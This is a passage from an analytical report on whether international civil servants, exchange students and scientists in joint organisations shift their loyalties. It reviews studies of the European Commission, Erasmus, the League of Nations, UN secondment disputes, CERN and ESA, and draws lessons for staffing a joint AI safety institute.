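Between the two surveys, in 2010 and 2011, the Commission split several departments, separating energy from transport, climate from environment, and justice from home affairs. It also regrouped its work on development and on neighbouring countries when the EU set up a diplomatic service. The Commission's political leaders imposed these changes with little input from staff, many of whom, in the divided departments, saw the splits as hostile.

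Since staff had not chosen the reorganisation, Murdoch and colleagues could treat it somewhat like an experiment. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which has three steps:

1. Subtract each person's 2008 score from their 2014 score. This removes everything fixed about the person, such as nationality or how pro-European they were on joining.
2. Average these changes separately for people in intact departments and people in reorganised ones.
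3. Subtract the first average from the second. This removes anything that affected everyone at the Commission equally, such as the arrival of a new team of commissioners between the surveys.

Support rose by 0.161 points in intact departments and fell by 0.163 in reorganised ones. The estimated effect of reorganisation is therefore −0.163 − 0.161 = −0.324 points.

The researchers obtained the same figure from a regression:

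Y = α + β₁ × (2014) + β₂ × (2014 × reorganised) + error

Y is a person's score in a given survey, and α is a separate starting level for each person. "2014" equals 1 in the second survey and 0 in the first, and "reorganised" equals 1 for people whose department was reorganised. So β₁ is the change in intact departments (0.161), β₂ is the extra change in reorganised ones (−0.324), and their sum is the change in reorganised departments (−0.163).

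The table gives the results for different groups. The ranges come from the published test statistics.

| Group | Change in intact departments | Change in reorganised departments | Gap | 95 per cent range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.161 | −0.163 | −0.324 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Women | +0.229 | −0.393 | −0.622 | −1.24 to 0.00 |
| Men | +0.143 | −0.052 | −0.195 | −0.52 to +0.13 |
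| Joined after 30 | +0.178 | −0.230 | −0.408 | −0.77 to −0.05 |
| Joined at 30 or younger | +0.128 | −0.059 | −0.187 | −0.68 to +0.30 |

Murdoch and colleagues expected the larger gap among people who joined after 30, reasoning that those who join younger should absorb the Commission's values more deeply and hold on to them better when the organisation changes. They also expected women to react more strongly, citing research suggesting that women pay more attention to relationships at work and have often had to overcome more obstacles to reach the same position.

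Both findings are shaky. Only about 40 of the 165 were women, and if a quarter of them worked in reorganised departments, the result for women depends on about ten people. The gap was significant for women and not for men, but the two gaps differ by 0.43 points with a standard error of about 0.36, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the difference between early and late joiners.

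### Interrupted socialization or resentment

Murdoch and colleagues treat the overall gap as evidence that the Commission shapes its officials' values. They argue that socialization needs a stable environment, and that a reorganisation breaks up working relationships and makes people uncertain. If attitudes then develop differently in reorganised departments, they reason that the reorganisation must have disrupted socialization that was already taking place.

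But the same gap could appear even if nobody had been socialized. Officials whose department was split against their wishes may have become annoyed with the Commission's leaders and less keen to see them govern Europe. The researchers' own theory allows for this, since it includes the idea that unpleasant surprises can turn staff against their organisation.

Support should have stopped rising if the reorganisation only interrupted socialization, but fallen if it caused resentment. It fell by 0.163 points, but the 95 per cent range of about −0.40 to +0.07 includes zero, so the data fit either explanation, or both.

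The rise in intact departments is more direct evidence of socialisation, but it is only weakly significant, with a range of −0.01 to +0.33. The method also can't explain the rise, because difference-in-differences isolates the effect of reorganisation. The change in intact departments includes the effects of the financial crisis and everything else that affected the whole Commission between 2008 and 2014. To isolate the effect of working at the Commission, the researchers would have needed to follow similar people who worked somewhere else.

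Even the gap is probably less certain than reported. About 43 of the 165 officials were in reorganised departments, all from a handful of departments. The calculation treated their answers as fully independent, but colleagues in one department go through the same events. People from reorganised departments were also overrepresented: they made up 26 per cent of the matched group but 17 per cent of the rest. If unhappy officials were especially likely to answer the second survey, the estimated gap is too large, as Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge.

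They also accept that they can't show internalization, and think their results are closer to Checkel's Type I socialization. They suspect role playing or imitation more than calculation, because calculation should be strongest among people whose careers are still at stake, but those who joined young changed least. This argument is weak, because someone who joined at 28 may be close to retirement by the time of the survey.

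### New leaders and staff cuts

Later studies of the Commission suggest that officials' stated views respond to how their department is doing and who runs it. In *Follow the Leader?* (2020), Murdoch and the same three colleagues used the 2008 and 2014 surveys again, this time with 162 matched officials. They found that a new commissioner or director-general could shift staff attitudes to the Commission's supranational role. The effect was strongest when the new leader was an outsider and when staff had frequent contact with their leaders.

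The first study had found no significant effect of changes in leadership, but it had not separated outsiders from insiders. New leaders may have persuaded their staff, or staff may have wanted to please them, and the researchers accept that incentives could have played a part. If staff views change with the leadership, they would be a poor basis for a cadre that is supposed to stay committed under different managers.

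Geys, Connolly and colleagues, in *Staff Reallocations and Employee Attitudes towards Organizational Aims*, matched the answers of 679 people who took both the 2014 survey and another in 2018. Between the surveys, the Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker moved staff towards its political priorities. Justice and home affairs gained staff, while development, education and health lost them. In the first year, staffing changes ranged from a 16 per cent cut to a 69 per cent increase.

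Support for the Commission's role fell significantly where departments lost staff, but did not reliably rise where they gained staff. Administrators and managers showed this pattern, but assistants, who are less involved in making policy, did not. The researchers explain the pattern through reciprocity, in which people support an organisation's aims when they feel that it supports them. This explanation is much closer to resentment than to interrupted socialization.

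In departments whose staffing stayed the same, estimated support fell slightly, which is also hard to reconcile with the socialization account. If a stable environment lets officials absorb the Commission's values, support in these departments should have risen. The estimated change was positive only where staff numbers had grown by more than 6 per cent. Some event between 2014 and 2018 may have lowered support throughout the Commission and hidden any socialization. But some other event, rather than socialization, may equally have produced the rise between 2008 and 2014.

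This study handles uncertainty better than the first because it allows for similar answers within departments. But it has only two surveys, so Geys and colleagues could not check whether attitudes in winning and losing departments were already diverging before 2015, though staffing trends had been similar.

The same surveys can also follow people who moved. In *The impact of external interaction on the governance beliefs of bureaucrats*, Connolly, Geys and colleagues use data on 893 officials surveyed in both 2014 and 2018, of whom 214 had changed department. They test whether officials' beliefs about the Commission's role change as their contacts with outside organisations change. This question is more relevant to secondees than the effect of staying in one office, because secondment replaces most of a person's daily contacts at once.

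Moving from a joint AI safety institute to pooled development would mean turning an institute that tests models into a project that builds them. Governments would probably impose this drastic reorganisation on established experts, and support at the Commission fell under roughly those conditions. Governments that wanted to keep the staff's goodwill would do well to involve them early and avoid taking resources from one team to expand another.

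### How this fits with Hooghe's result

Murdoch and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the view, usually attributed to Hooghe, that international organisations do not socialize their staff. The two sets of results are much closer than the conclusions drawn from them. Murdoch and colleagues' five-point scale spans four points and Hooghe's seven-point scale spans six, so a change on the first must be multiplied by 1.5 to compare it with the second. The rise of 0.161 in intact departments becomes 0.24 points over about five and a half years, or 0.044 a year. At that rate, an official would need about 23 years to move one point on Hooghe's scale.

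For all 165 officials, including those in reorganised departments, the average change was about 0.08 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to roughly 0.02 points a year on Hooghe's scale, or one point in 48 years. Hooghe estimated one point in 71 years, with a wide margin of error that easily includes the newer figure. The newer average can't be distinguished from zero either.

Both studies are compatible with either no socialization among established officials or a slow drift towards the Commission's values. Both suggest that a large change within a few years is unlikely. Even at the faster rate in intact departments, a four-year secondment would add less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The newer research also provides good evidence that officials' support can rise or fall with events at work, which a single survey would miss.

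### Exchange students before and after

University exchanges last about as long as a short secondment, and students go home afterwards. The EU's Erasmus programme, which began in 1987, lets students spend up to a year at a university in another European country. One aim of its founding decision was to develop "a pool of graduates with direct experience of intra-Community cooperation" as a basis for closer cooperation later. This closely resembles the cadre argument for joint AI safety institutes.

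Researchers have surveyed Erasmus students before and after their exchange and compared them with students who stayed at home. *Does ERASMUS Student Mobility Promote a European Identity?* (Sigalas, 2009) followed 161 mostly British students who went to continental Europe, 241 continental students who came to England, and 60 students who stayed at an English university. *Rethinking the 'Erasmus Effect' on European Identity* (Mitchell, 2015) surveyed 1,435 exchange students and 294 others in six countries. *Contact and Community* (Stoeckel, 2016) began with 1,206 German students who went abroad and 291 who did not, and surveyed them three times.

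The table compares their results on scales from 0 to 6. For Sigalas, it shows only the students who left England, because the students who stayed there are a poor comparison for Germans or Italians. The last column subtracts the change among those who stayed from the change among those who went.

| Study and measure | Went abroad | Stayed at home | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigalas: pride in being European | 4.04 to 4.14 | 2.73 to 3.08 | −0.25 |
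| Sigalas: attachment to Europe | 3.51 to 3.72 | 2.57 to 2.60 | +0.18 |
| Mitchell: identification with Europe | 3.79 to 3.91 | 3.78 to 3.21 | +0.69 |
| Stoeckel: European identity, one term abroad | 3.77 to 3.91 | 3.62 to 3.52 | +0.24 |
| Stoeckel: European identity, two terms abroad | 3.87 to 4.12 | 3.59 to 3.64 | +0.20 |

Sigalas concluded that Erasmus does not create a European identity. The share of students who saw themselves as primarily European hardly changed in either exchange group, and students who came to England became less proud of being European (4.31 before, 4.00 after). The British students, however, became somewhat more attached to Europe and came to feel they had more in common with other Europeans.

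The people who went on exchange had also been much more attached than the stay-at-home group before they left, by almost a full point. The exchange added about a fifth of a point. If researchers had surveyed both groups only afterwards, they would have found a gap of more than a point and could have attributed all of it to the exchange.

Mitchell reached the opposite conclusion, and the difference of 0.69 points between exchange students and those who stayed at home is large. However, exchange students' identification with Europe rose by only 0.12 points. The other 0.57 points come from a drop among the students who stayed at home, over about six months. If the public had turned against Europe that winter, exchange may have protected students from that change, and 0.69 would be a fair estimate of its effect. If the drop was limited to the 261 stay-at-home students who answered both times,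 the true effect could be much closer to 0.12.

Mitchell's other measure, whether students ever thought of themselves as European, is more convincing. The share who never did fell from 10.4 to 4.6 per cent among exchange students and did not change significantly among students who did not go on exchange.

The disagreement may arise partly because nearly everyone in Sigalas's exchange groups was either a British student or a student who went to Britain. In Mitchell's survey, these two groups were the exceptions, with no average gain in identification with Europe. But this explanation is incomplete, because Sigalas's British students did become more attached to Europe.

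Stoeckel's study is the most useful of the three for judging secondment because it followed some students after they came home. Students who had spent one term abroad still had their small gain in European identity five months after their return. If they had been role playing, we would expect the gain to fade once they were back among their old friends. Among the Dutch secondees, loyalty to the EU as a whole was also about as common after return as during secondment, but loyalty to the Commission was less common. A broad identity may last better after return than loyalty to an employer does.

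However, more than half of Stoeckel's exchange students had dropped out by the third survey. The dropouts had similar backgrounds and initial views to the students who stayed, but those who had become less enthusiastic about Europe may have been less willing to keep answering questions about it.

In Stoeckel's survey, European identity grew more among students who had more contact with other international students, while contact with students from the host country made no detectable difference. In Mitchell's survey, both kinds of contact were associated with stronger identification with Europe, but the association was stronger for contact with other international students. Students who mixed mainly with people from their own country gained less.

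If this applies to AI evaluators, a joint institute with staff from many countries should do more to build a common identity than a staff swap between two national institutes. An evaluator on a swap would be a foreigner among hosts, like an exchange student with only local friends. But students who were already growing more attached to Europe may have sought out international friends, so the friendships may be partly a result of that change.

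Students also differ from secondees in ways that probably make them easier to influence. Stoeckel's students were about 23 on average, and had no employer at home who would decide on their next job. But a secondment can last several times as long as a term abroad. The surveys also measured identity rather than loyalty.

Sigalas points out that regression to the mean can mislead anyone who evaluates such a programme. People who score unusually low in a first survey tend to score higher in the second even if nothing has happened to them, because some of the low scores were due to a bad day or a hasty answer. Among the students who stayed in England, the scores of those who began with little pride in being European rose from 1.85 to 2.38. A joint AI safety institute that surveyed its most sceptical secondees on arrival and again two years later would probably find that they had become more favourable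 to international cooperation. To learn whether the institute contributed to the change, governments would have to put the same questions to equally sceptical colleagues who had stayed at home.

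## What staff and governments did when loyalties conflicted

Officials lose nothing by expressing support for the Commission in a questionnaire. Historical records can show what people did when loyalty put their job, income or safe return home at risk. In 1939 and 1940, staff of the League of Nations had to decide whether to stay at their posts as Europe went to war. Decades later, several officials on loan to the United Nations broke with their governments and lost their UN jobs.

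### Leaving or staying in 1939 and 1940

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, employed the first large staffs of international civil servants. Both were based in Geneva. After Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, officials of the League and its agencies could either leave with full benefits or stay on. Those who stayed had some reason for hope, since Switzerland was neutral and senior figures still expected the organisations to continue.

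*The Determinants of 'International Men'* (Kim and Gray, 2025) uses pension, personnel and payment files to study who left. Kim and Gray expected staff who had once worked for their home government to leave more often, because such a career suggests national loyalty (selection). They also expected long-serving staff to stay more often, because they had had more time to absorb the organisation's values (socialization).

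The files don't record what each person chose in September 1939, so Kim and Gray inferred it from a later payment. In May and June 1940, as the war spread through western Europe, the two organisations gave staff 24 hours to choose between suspending their contracts and resigning, and paid them an indemnity for the lost income. Only people still in service then could receive it, so Kim and Gray counted every recipient as having stayed.

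The dataset covers 1,255 people, from economists to typists and doorkeepers, but has complete information on only 638. Of these, 580 worked for the League and 58 for the ILO. The table shows how much each characteristic changed the estimated chance of staying, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Characteristic | League | ILO |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work for the home government | −9 (4) | −28 (11) |
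| One more year of service | +0.4 (0.3) | +3 (1) |
| Swiss nationality | +26 (5) | +58 (20) |
| Woman | +9 (4) | +7 (14) |
| Dual nationality | −13 (8) | +46 (31) |
| Home country among the Allies in 1939 | +6 (5) | +2 (15) |
| Home country among the Axis powers in 1939 | −10 (7) | −4 (19) |

The estimates also account for people's age when they joined, whether they did substantive or administrative work, the size of their home country's economy and, for the ILO, whether they had experienced the First World War as a soldier or journalist.

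About a quarter of the League sample stayed. Former government employees were 9 percentage points less likely to stay than otherwise similar colleagues, with a 95 per cent range of about 1 to 17 points. The estimated gap for the ILO is in the same direction and much larger, but it could be anywhere from 6 to 50 points.

Longer service made no reliable difference at the League. At the ILO, each additional year was associated with a chance of staying about 3 percentage points higher. This estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, though it reaches the usual 5 per cent level in a second analysis using a different kind of regression.

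The ILO results rest on very few people, because only about 12 of the 58 in the sample stayed, roughly one for each characteristic in the analysis. Much of the information about ILO careers comes from biographies of 70 officials whom the organisation considered important, and nobody knows how it chose them. The 58 are also unusual, in that 21 per cent of them received the indemnity, compared with 39 per cent of ILO staff in the full dataset. The League sample is much closer to the League staff as a whole.

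The result on length of service has another problem. Kim and Gray measured service up to the day a person left or received the indemnity. Suppose two people joined in autumn 1930, and one left in September 1939 while the other stayed until June 1940. The second has served longer simply because of staying, so some link between service and staying would appear even if nobody had been socialized.

The indemnity payment is also an imperfect sign of loyalty. The ILO moved its remaining staff to Montreal, and parts of the League moved to Princeton. Staff whom the organisations kept on without suspending their contracts may not have received the indemnity, and the analysis would then count some of the most committed staff as having left. Some recipients did continue working afterwards, so the measure captures at least some of those who stayed.

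### Who had somewhere else to go

People may also have stayed because they had no good alternative, without being especially devoted to international cooperation. Nationality was the strongest predictor in both organisations. A Swiss official who stayed in Geneva was already at home in a neutral country, and a German or Italian who disliked the regime at home might have stayed at the League to avoid going back.

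Kim and Gray tried to account for these exit options by including Swiss nationality, the home country's side in the war and its economic output, because they reasoned that richer countries offered better jobs. The link with earlier government work remained. But these variables mostly describe countries rather than individual staff, and earlier government work itself provided an exit option. Unlike a career typist who had joined the League at 22, a former finance ministry official had old colleagues to call and perhaps a post to go back to, in a country that suddenly needed experienced administrators.

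The result is therefore good evidence that people with a government background were more likely to leave, but not that they left out of national loyalty. The finding on dual nationals gives some reason to doubt the loyalty explanation. Kim and Gray treated dual nationality as a sign of an international outlook, but League staff with two nationalities were, if anything, less likely to stay. That makes more sense if a second nationality gave them another place to go.

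Kim and Gray call these results preliminary. They planned to add data on each person's salary, whether the appointment was temporary or permanent, and whether the person was married to a colleague. The type of appointment could matter a lot if people with government backgrounds more often held temporary posts. A newer version may leave out the ILO, since Kim's Maxwell School page lists an April 2026 talk that has the same main title but mentions only the League.

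Every secondee at a joint AI safety institute could leave for a home employer that expects them back, an option some League officials lacked. In a serious dispute between member governments, the institute would probably lose its secondees before its permanent staff, regardless of how either group felt about the institute. A pooled development project staffed the same way would face a similar risk, and it could lose people who knew how its most advanced systems worked.

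The League also left behind something like a cadre of international staff. Kim and Gray report that many people in their dataset later worked at the UN, which could draw on staff with years of experience in the older organisations. Kim and Gray don't say how many moved, or whether those who had stayed through 1940 were more likely to, so the moves may reflect useful experience as much as lasting loyalty.

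### The Yakimetz case

The International Court of Justice's *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987) describes what happened to a UN official who broke with the government that had lent him. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet national, had worked at the UN from 1969 to 1974, according to the Court's *Reading of the Advisory Opinion* (1987). He returned in 1977 on a five-year appointment to check Russian translations, and moved to a planning office in 1981. At the end of 1982 the UN extended his appointment by a year. His letter of appointment described him as on secondment from the Soviet government.

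On 8 February 1983 the head of Yakimetz's office told him that he intended to request another contract extension for him. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he told the Soviet mission that he was resigning from his Soviet government positions. In October he asked the UN for an extension or, preferably, a career appointment. The UN replied in November that it did not intend to keep him beyond 26 December, when his contract ran out.

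A senior aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that an extension had required Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused". Another senior official wrote to the newspaper that a person on loan returns to their government unless that government agrees otherwise. Yet the General Assembly had decided that staff on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment after five years of good service. Yakimetz argued that the UN could not have considered him properly if it believed it needed Soviet permission.

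He took the case to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard disputes between the organisation and its staff. The Tribunal ruled that he had no right to expect a renewal, because his contract was a secondment and renewing it would have required his government's consent. The Secretary-General could legally have offered him a career appointment but did not have to, and the Tribunal accepted that the Secretary-General had given the matter reasonable consideration.

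The International Court of Justice reviewed the ruling in 1987. It found unanimously that the Tribunal had not failed to exercise its jurisdiction, and by eleven votes to three that the Tribunal had made no error of law concerning the UN Charter. The Court held that its role was not to retry the case, so its opinion did not fully endorse the ruling. Judge Schwebel, one of the three who voted against the second finding, dissented and found the Tribunal's reasoning on the legal obstacle obscure (International Court of Justice, 1987).

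The case is weak evidence about loyalty to the UN, because Yakimetz may have wanted to live in the United States, or to get away from the Soviet government, without feeling strongly about his employer. It is much better evidence of how a government can control someone on loan. The Charter forbade Yakimetz to take Soviet instructions, and his superior wanted to keep him, but he still could not expect to have his secondment renewed without Soviet consent. A government with that power has little need to issue instructions, because any secondee who hopes to stay knows that the next contract requires its approval.

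### Three Chinese reporters and the right to return

A similar dispute ended differently in the UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* (May 1990). Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao had produced Chinese verbatim records of UN meetings since 1984. Their performance was very good or excellent, and in 1989 their department recommended all three for probationary appointments, the normal route to a permanent career. The UN instead asked China to extend their secondments for two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of the year and said it would propose successors.

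All three said they feared going back after the events in Beijing that year, and two had taken part in protests against the Chinese government's response to the student demonstrations. They also alleged that China made its nationals hand over UN salary, and that it was removing them because they refused, while three colleagues recruited with them could stay. The Tribunal did not rule on the alleged payments because that claim was not properly before it.

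The UN refused them permanent posts. It argued that Chinese diplomats needed to trust the people who recorded their words, and that political hostility among the staff would disrupt the work. It also wanted to protect a rotation system linked to a training programme in Beijing, and said that qualified Chinese language staff would be very hard to recruit without the programme. The Tribunal found no evidence for these worries. Nobody had complained about the three, and the files contained no sign that China had threatened to end the programme.

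The Tribunal ruled in the three reporters' favour mainly because they had never truly been on secondment. It defined a secondee as someone who is posted away from an employer but keeps the right to return to employment there, along with rights to promotion and a pension. Nobody had put such terms in writing for the reporters. Zhou had been a student before the training course and Yao had taught at an agricultural college, so it was unclear what government post either could have returned to.

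Because they had not been genuinely seconded, the Secretary-General had no right to let China decide whether they stayed. The Tribunal ordered the UN to give them career appointments or pay each three years' salary. The ruling had consequences beyond these staff members, because the UN usually recorded a loan from a government only with a note on the letter of appointment, as it had done here.

The right to return protects secondees by guaranteeing them a job, but under the Tribunal's reasoning it also obliges the host to take the government's decision into account. The three reporters won because they did not have this protection. An expert with a secure post at a national AI agency would therefore be in a weaker position than they were to stay at a joint institute against the agency's wishes.

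An institute could reduce this control by letting secondees apply for permanent posts without their government's consent. Governments might then lend fewer people. The UN had a similar fear in 1989 and gave way, although the Tribunal considered the danger speculative. An institute would find it even harder to refuse a country's requests if it relied on that country for most of its experts on the leading models.

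### How governments use the people they lend

China's conduct in 1989 was unusually heavy-handed. At the European Commission, governments seem to differ mainly in how much effort they put into using their secondees. Trondal and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Statskontoret, a Swedish government agency, which indicated that Britain used its secondees to influence the Commission. Britain had an explicit policy for this, and the Cabinet Office, at the centre of the British government, coordinated it closely. Sweden admitted it had no overall strategy for its own secondees.

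The evidence on France is weaker. A Scandinavian secondee told the researchers that the French government consulted its secondees directly and used them "to the maximum". A former Dutch secondee believed that France and Ireland also had good control over their nationals among the Commission's permanent officials. These are outsiders' impressions, and people may be quick to suspect that a rival government uses its nationals more effectively than their own does. The researchers did not interview French, British or Irish secondees. None of this evidence identifies a Commission decision that a secondee changed on a government's behalf.

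It is also old, and Britain has since left the EU. But a documented government policy is stronger evidence than an impression, and it helps explain why the fear of Trojan horses persisted even though the 2011 survey found that most secondees leaned towards the Commission. A country with a good system for using its secondees needs only a few of them in the right departments.

Where governments showed little interest, secondees often kept in touch on their own initiative. Trondal and colleagues found that secondees initiated most of the contact with their home organisations, partly to share what they were learning and partly so that their employers would not forget them when jobs came up. One Dutch secondee sent a newsletter to colleagues in The Hague and regularly went back for days held for seconded staff, but senior managers paid little attention. Secondees can therefore become useful informants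 even if their government has not planned for it.

Governments would have stronger reasons to cultivate experts at a joint AI safety institute, because they would benefit immediately from learning that a rival country's unreleased model had failed a safety test or shown an unexpected ability.

### Leaders' nationality and who benefits

Senior posts offer more influence than secondment, and the evidence about their effects is better. In records from 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's share of an agency's professional staff tends to rise when one of its nationals takes charge. This holds after allowing for lasting ties between particular countries and agencies and for general changes over time. Countries with close links to the leader's home country also tend to gain. In more recent years, leaders from developing countries have accounted for more of the effect than leaders from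 rich ones.

These leaders may not have favoured their compatriots deliberately. Countries tend to give an agency more voluntary funding when one of their nationals leads it, and donors often have a say in who works on the programmes they pay for. An agency may also start more joint projects with the leader's country and need staff who know that country. When José Graziano, a Brazilian, led the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, he promoted Brazil's "Zero Hunger" strategy and brought in Brazilian experts. He may have wanted to help Brazil, but he also knew the programme and the people who had run it.

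More staff from one country does not prove that an agency's decisions favour that country. *Towards the Greater Good?* (Gehring and Schneider, 2018) studied spending under European commissioners for agriculture, who were responsible for a fund that made up the largest part of the EU budget. A country's share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, or about 850 million euros a year, when its national held the post. Countries' shares had not been diverging before the appointments.

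The finding is a reason not to rely on promises of independence from governments, since commissioners make them just as secondees do. But commissioners are politicians who depend on a national government for nomination and renomination, and they often hope for a future in the party in power. They also control large sums of money, whereas secondees cannot approve the results of their own work. The finding therefore applies more to the director of a joint AI safety institute, or to a board that divides research money among countries, than to the institute's evaluators.

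### Loyalty, career dependence and knowledge

An official may favour their own country because they feel loyal to it, because their career depends on it, or because they know it better. Suppose a joint AI safety institute needs an outside laboratory to run expensive tests, and a secondee recommends one in her own country. She may want her country to have the contract. She may expect the ministry that funds the laboratory to decide on her next job. Or she may know from years of working with the laboratory that its results are reliable, but have only read about its foreign competitors.

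Her recommendation would look the same whether the reason was her career, her knowledge or her loyalty, but different changes would affect it. If her career were the reason, a guaranteed post elsewhere should make her more impartial. If her knowledge were the reason, getting equally good information about the other laboratories from colleagues should do so. If neither made a difference, loyalty would be the more likely explanation, although she might also have absorbed one country's idea of good testing without realising it.

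Someone who knows a laboratory well also knows its weaknesses, so an official who favours their country only out of familiarity should sometimes be its best-informed critic. The former Dutch secondee whose critical reading annoyed colleagues at home seems to have been such a critic, and believed that this had saved their department from serious mistakes. Familiarity would not so easily explain an official who reported only good news about their country.

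The historical cases rarely allow such comparisons. Former government employees at the League may have felt more loyal to their countries, had better jobs to return to, or simply known whom to ask for work. The agriculture commissioners had political careers to protect, but they also knew which kinds of support suited farmers at home. The two UN disputes are clearer, since the governments' power over renewals is on record, but they involved people who had already fallen out with their governments, so we cannot tell from them how many others kept quiet to stay in their posts.

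Career dependence is probably the easiest of the three for an institute to change, and the evidence on its importance is mixed. Secondees in the 2011 survey who expected to return to their old employer were only slightly less independent than the rest. But that survey asked about ordinary policy work, in which governments often showed little interest. Yakimetz and the Chinese reporters lost their jobs after open political conflict with governments that cared a great deal. An institute would therefore need to protect its evaluators' careers most when they test the models that matter most to the countries that sent them. For example, it could have governments agree before the tests begin not to recall any evaluator until the results are out.

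## Observation of scientists and officials at work in joint organisations

Few secondees break with their government as openly as Yakimetz did. To study ordinary working days, some researchers have spent months or years inside joint organisations, sitting in on meetings, joining staff for lunch and taking notes. This method, called ethnography, can reveal behaviour that people would not think to mention in a questionnaire. It also provides most of the evidence on scientists and engineers, because the 2011 survey reached few people in research departments.

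### How physicists cooperate at CERN

Knorr-Cetina's *How Superorganisms Change* draws on fieldwork that began in 1987 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She regularly attended and taped the physicists' meetings, read their internal notes and proposals, and collected several thousand pages of interviews.

An experiment at CERN consists of a detector several storeys high, which records particle collisions, and a collaboration of physicists who build and use it. The experiment can last up to twenty years. The physicists come from independent institutes around the world, which contribute money, staff and skills. When Knorr-Cetina was writing, these institutes relied on informal agreements that had no legal force even when written down, so they could not sue a partner that failed to do its share.

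Knorr-Cetina found that the physicists' very close cooperation had little to do with "common bonds, rootedness, fraternity or group identity", even though the arrangement was so loose. Much of it came from the detector. Each group worked on a part that had to fit the others, so people could tell from the state of the equipment what to do next and needed few orders from above. Physicists said they lived with their detector for so long that they came to love it.

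They also talked about it constantly. At meetings, each group reported what it had tried and exactly how the equipment had responded. They kept talking in the cafeteria until one in the morning and on runs through the nearby vineyards. Everyone knew what the others had promised to do, and people felt obliged to do it.

The prospect of working together again also kept people reliable. Physicists start planning the next experiment while the current one is still running, and anyone who hopes to join it needs partners who trust them. This reliability looks partly like Checkel's strategic calculation, though after ten years on one detector it may well have become a habit or a conviction.

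Collaborations looked after their members' careers. At a 1991 meeting of the UA2 experiment, the person announcing forthcoming conferences handed round a list of everyone who had given a talk in the past four years, so that members could decide whose turn it was. Speakers did not need to have done the work they presented. It mattered more whether they had already had a chance to speak, or needed to be seen because they were looking for a job.

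The physicists avoided votes and open confrontations where they could. In 1989 the head of online operations, worried about the ageing computer that recorded the experiment's data, asked the manufacturer how the reliability of such machines declined with age. This information would have let the physicists estimate how much data they stood to lose by waiting, though it would not have settled when to replace the computer. Knorr-Cetina often saw people keep adding detail until one option looked obvious. A dispute that ends this way has no clear loser, which must help when the people answer to different employers in different countries.

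### Where institutes and governments still pulled

Agreement was hardest to reach when a new collaboration was forming and had to choose its technology. An institute might have spent years developing one type of detector and not want a rival type chosen. Knorr-Cetina describes broken friendships, shifting coalitions and cliques of people who had worked together before. Offending a group could also mean offending its home country.

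Competing groups ran simulations, built prototypes and reported their results until one design fell behind. Its supporters usually stayed and worked on another design, because the decision seemed to be based on the tests. But Knorr-Cetina points out that a design could also fall behind because its supporters lacked the staff or money to develop it. A well-funded group could therefore win a contest that looked purely technical, and much of the groups' funding depends on national governments.

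Nationality otherwise plays little part in Knorr-Cetina's account of daily work. This is only weak evidence that it didn't matter, because the study was designed to examine how physicists reach agreement, not national loyalty. It also didn't compare the experiment with a similar one staffed from a single country, so it can't show whether international teams cooperate differently from national ones.

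The physicists were more committed to the experiment than to CERN. They called the laboratory's administration "the structure", and they were also doctoral students or university teachers. A collaboration could in principle take its work elsewhere, so CERN could not assume that its physicists would stay. Samuel Ting, who led one of CERN's experiments, also submitted a proposal to a rival collider planned in Texas. That proposal failed, and no whole collaboration had yet moved between laboratories.

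Solidarity around a task is therefore different from allegiance to an institution. The physicists helped one another because they all wanted the detector to work, and they could do so without any opinion on whether CERN should have more power over its member states. Someone with allegiance to an institution would put its interests first even if the task changed or another organisation offered a better place to do the same work. In most of the surveys, Commission staff answered questions about something closer to allegiance.

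Solidarity around a task can outlast a single project. When a CERN experiment ends, the collaboration disbands, and its members help to form new ones. These scientists are the closest thing in the research to a working cadre, and their solidarity does not seem to have required weakening anyone's national identity. But it depends on the prospect of another experiment that needs the same skills. People who expected no further joint projects would have less reason to protect their reputation with foreign colleagues.

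Sciences differ in how communally they work. Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares particle physics with molecular biology, and the earlier paper contrasts the communal life of physics experiments with the small groups and networks of bench science. Particle physicists have little choice but to cooperate, because nobody can build a huge detector alone. Evaluators who can each test an AI model alone may need one another much less.

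### Engineers and scientists at the European Space Agency

Conflict was more open at the European Space Agency (ESA), which develops satellites and space missions for its member states. In *Launching Europe*, Zabusky (1995) studied cooperation on ESA's science missions and found that people could work together without merging their interests. Cooperation consisted of continual negotiation and conflict over differences that often could not be reconciled, and participants made use of their differences in occupation and nationality.

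A scientist may want a heavier instrument because it will collect better data, while an engineer wants a lighter one because the satellite is close to its weight limit. They may argue for years without agreeing, but each knows that the mission will fail without the other. If one is German and the other Italian, they may joke or complain about national habits while they argue. Zabusky sees such differences as part of how the work gets done, so a joint organisation can probably tolerate a good deal of national feeling among its staff.

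Nationality also matters at ESA because of how the agency is funded. Member states expect contracts for their own industries in return for their contributions, an arrangement known as geographical return. On an ESA blog, the director general at the time criticised governments that demanded this return in every programme. An anonymous commenter replied that nationality affected hiring as well: "I felt more European before joining ESA. At ESA, I learned that nationality matters."

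One commenter's complaint can't show how common this experience is, but it fits the 2011 finding that secondees who felt treated like permanent staff were more likely to act like them. Allocating jobs by country may keep governments paying, but it also regularly reminds staff of their nationality.

More recent fieldwork on European space programmes has concentrated on politics. *Crafting Europe from outer space* examines relations between science, industry and the state in human spaceflight, with particular attention to how ESA trains astronauts. It draws on archives, observation at ESA's technical centres and at control centres, and 182 interviews, including with officials, scientists and crew members. It is much larger than most workplace studies, but it does not test whether staff change their loyalties.

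*A Rocket to Protect*, based on two years of fieldwork in the European space sector, is about Europe's wish for strategic autonomy and rockets with both civilian and military uses. For decades, public accounts of European space activity stressed science, exploration and benefits to society. More recently, leaders have placed much more emphasis on its European identity. The scientists Zabusky studied worked in the earlier climate, and governments that see space as a matter of security may now watch the same kind of work more closely.

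### Shared habits and national networks in Brussels

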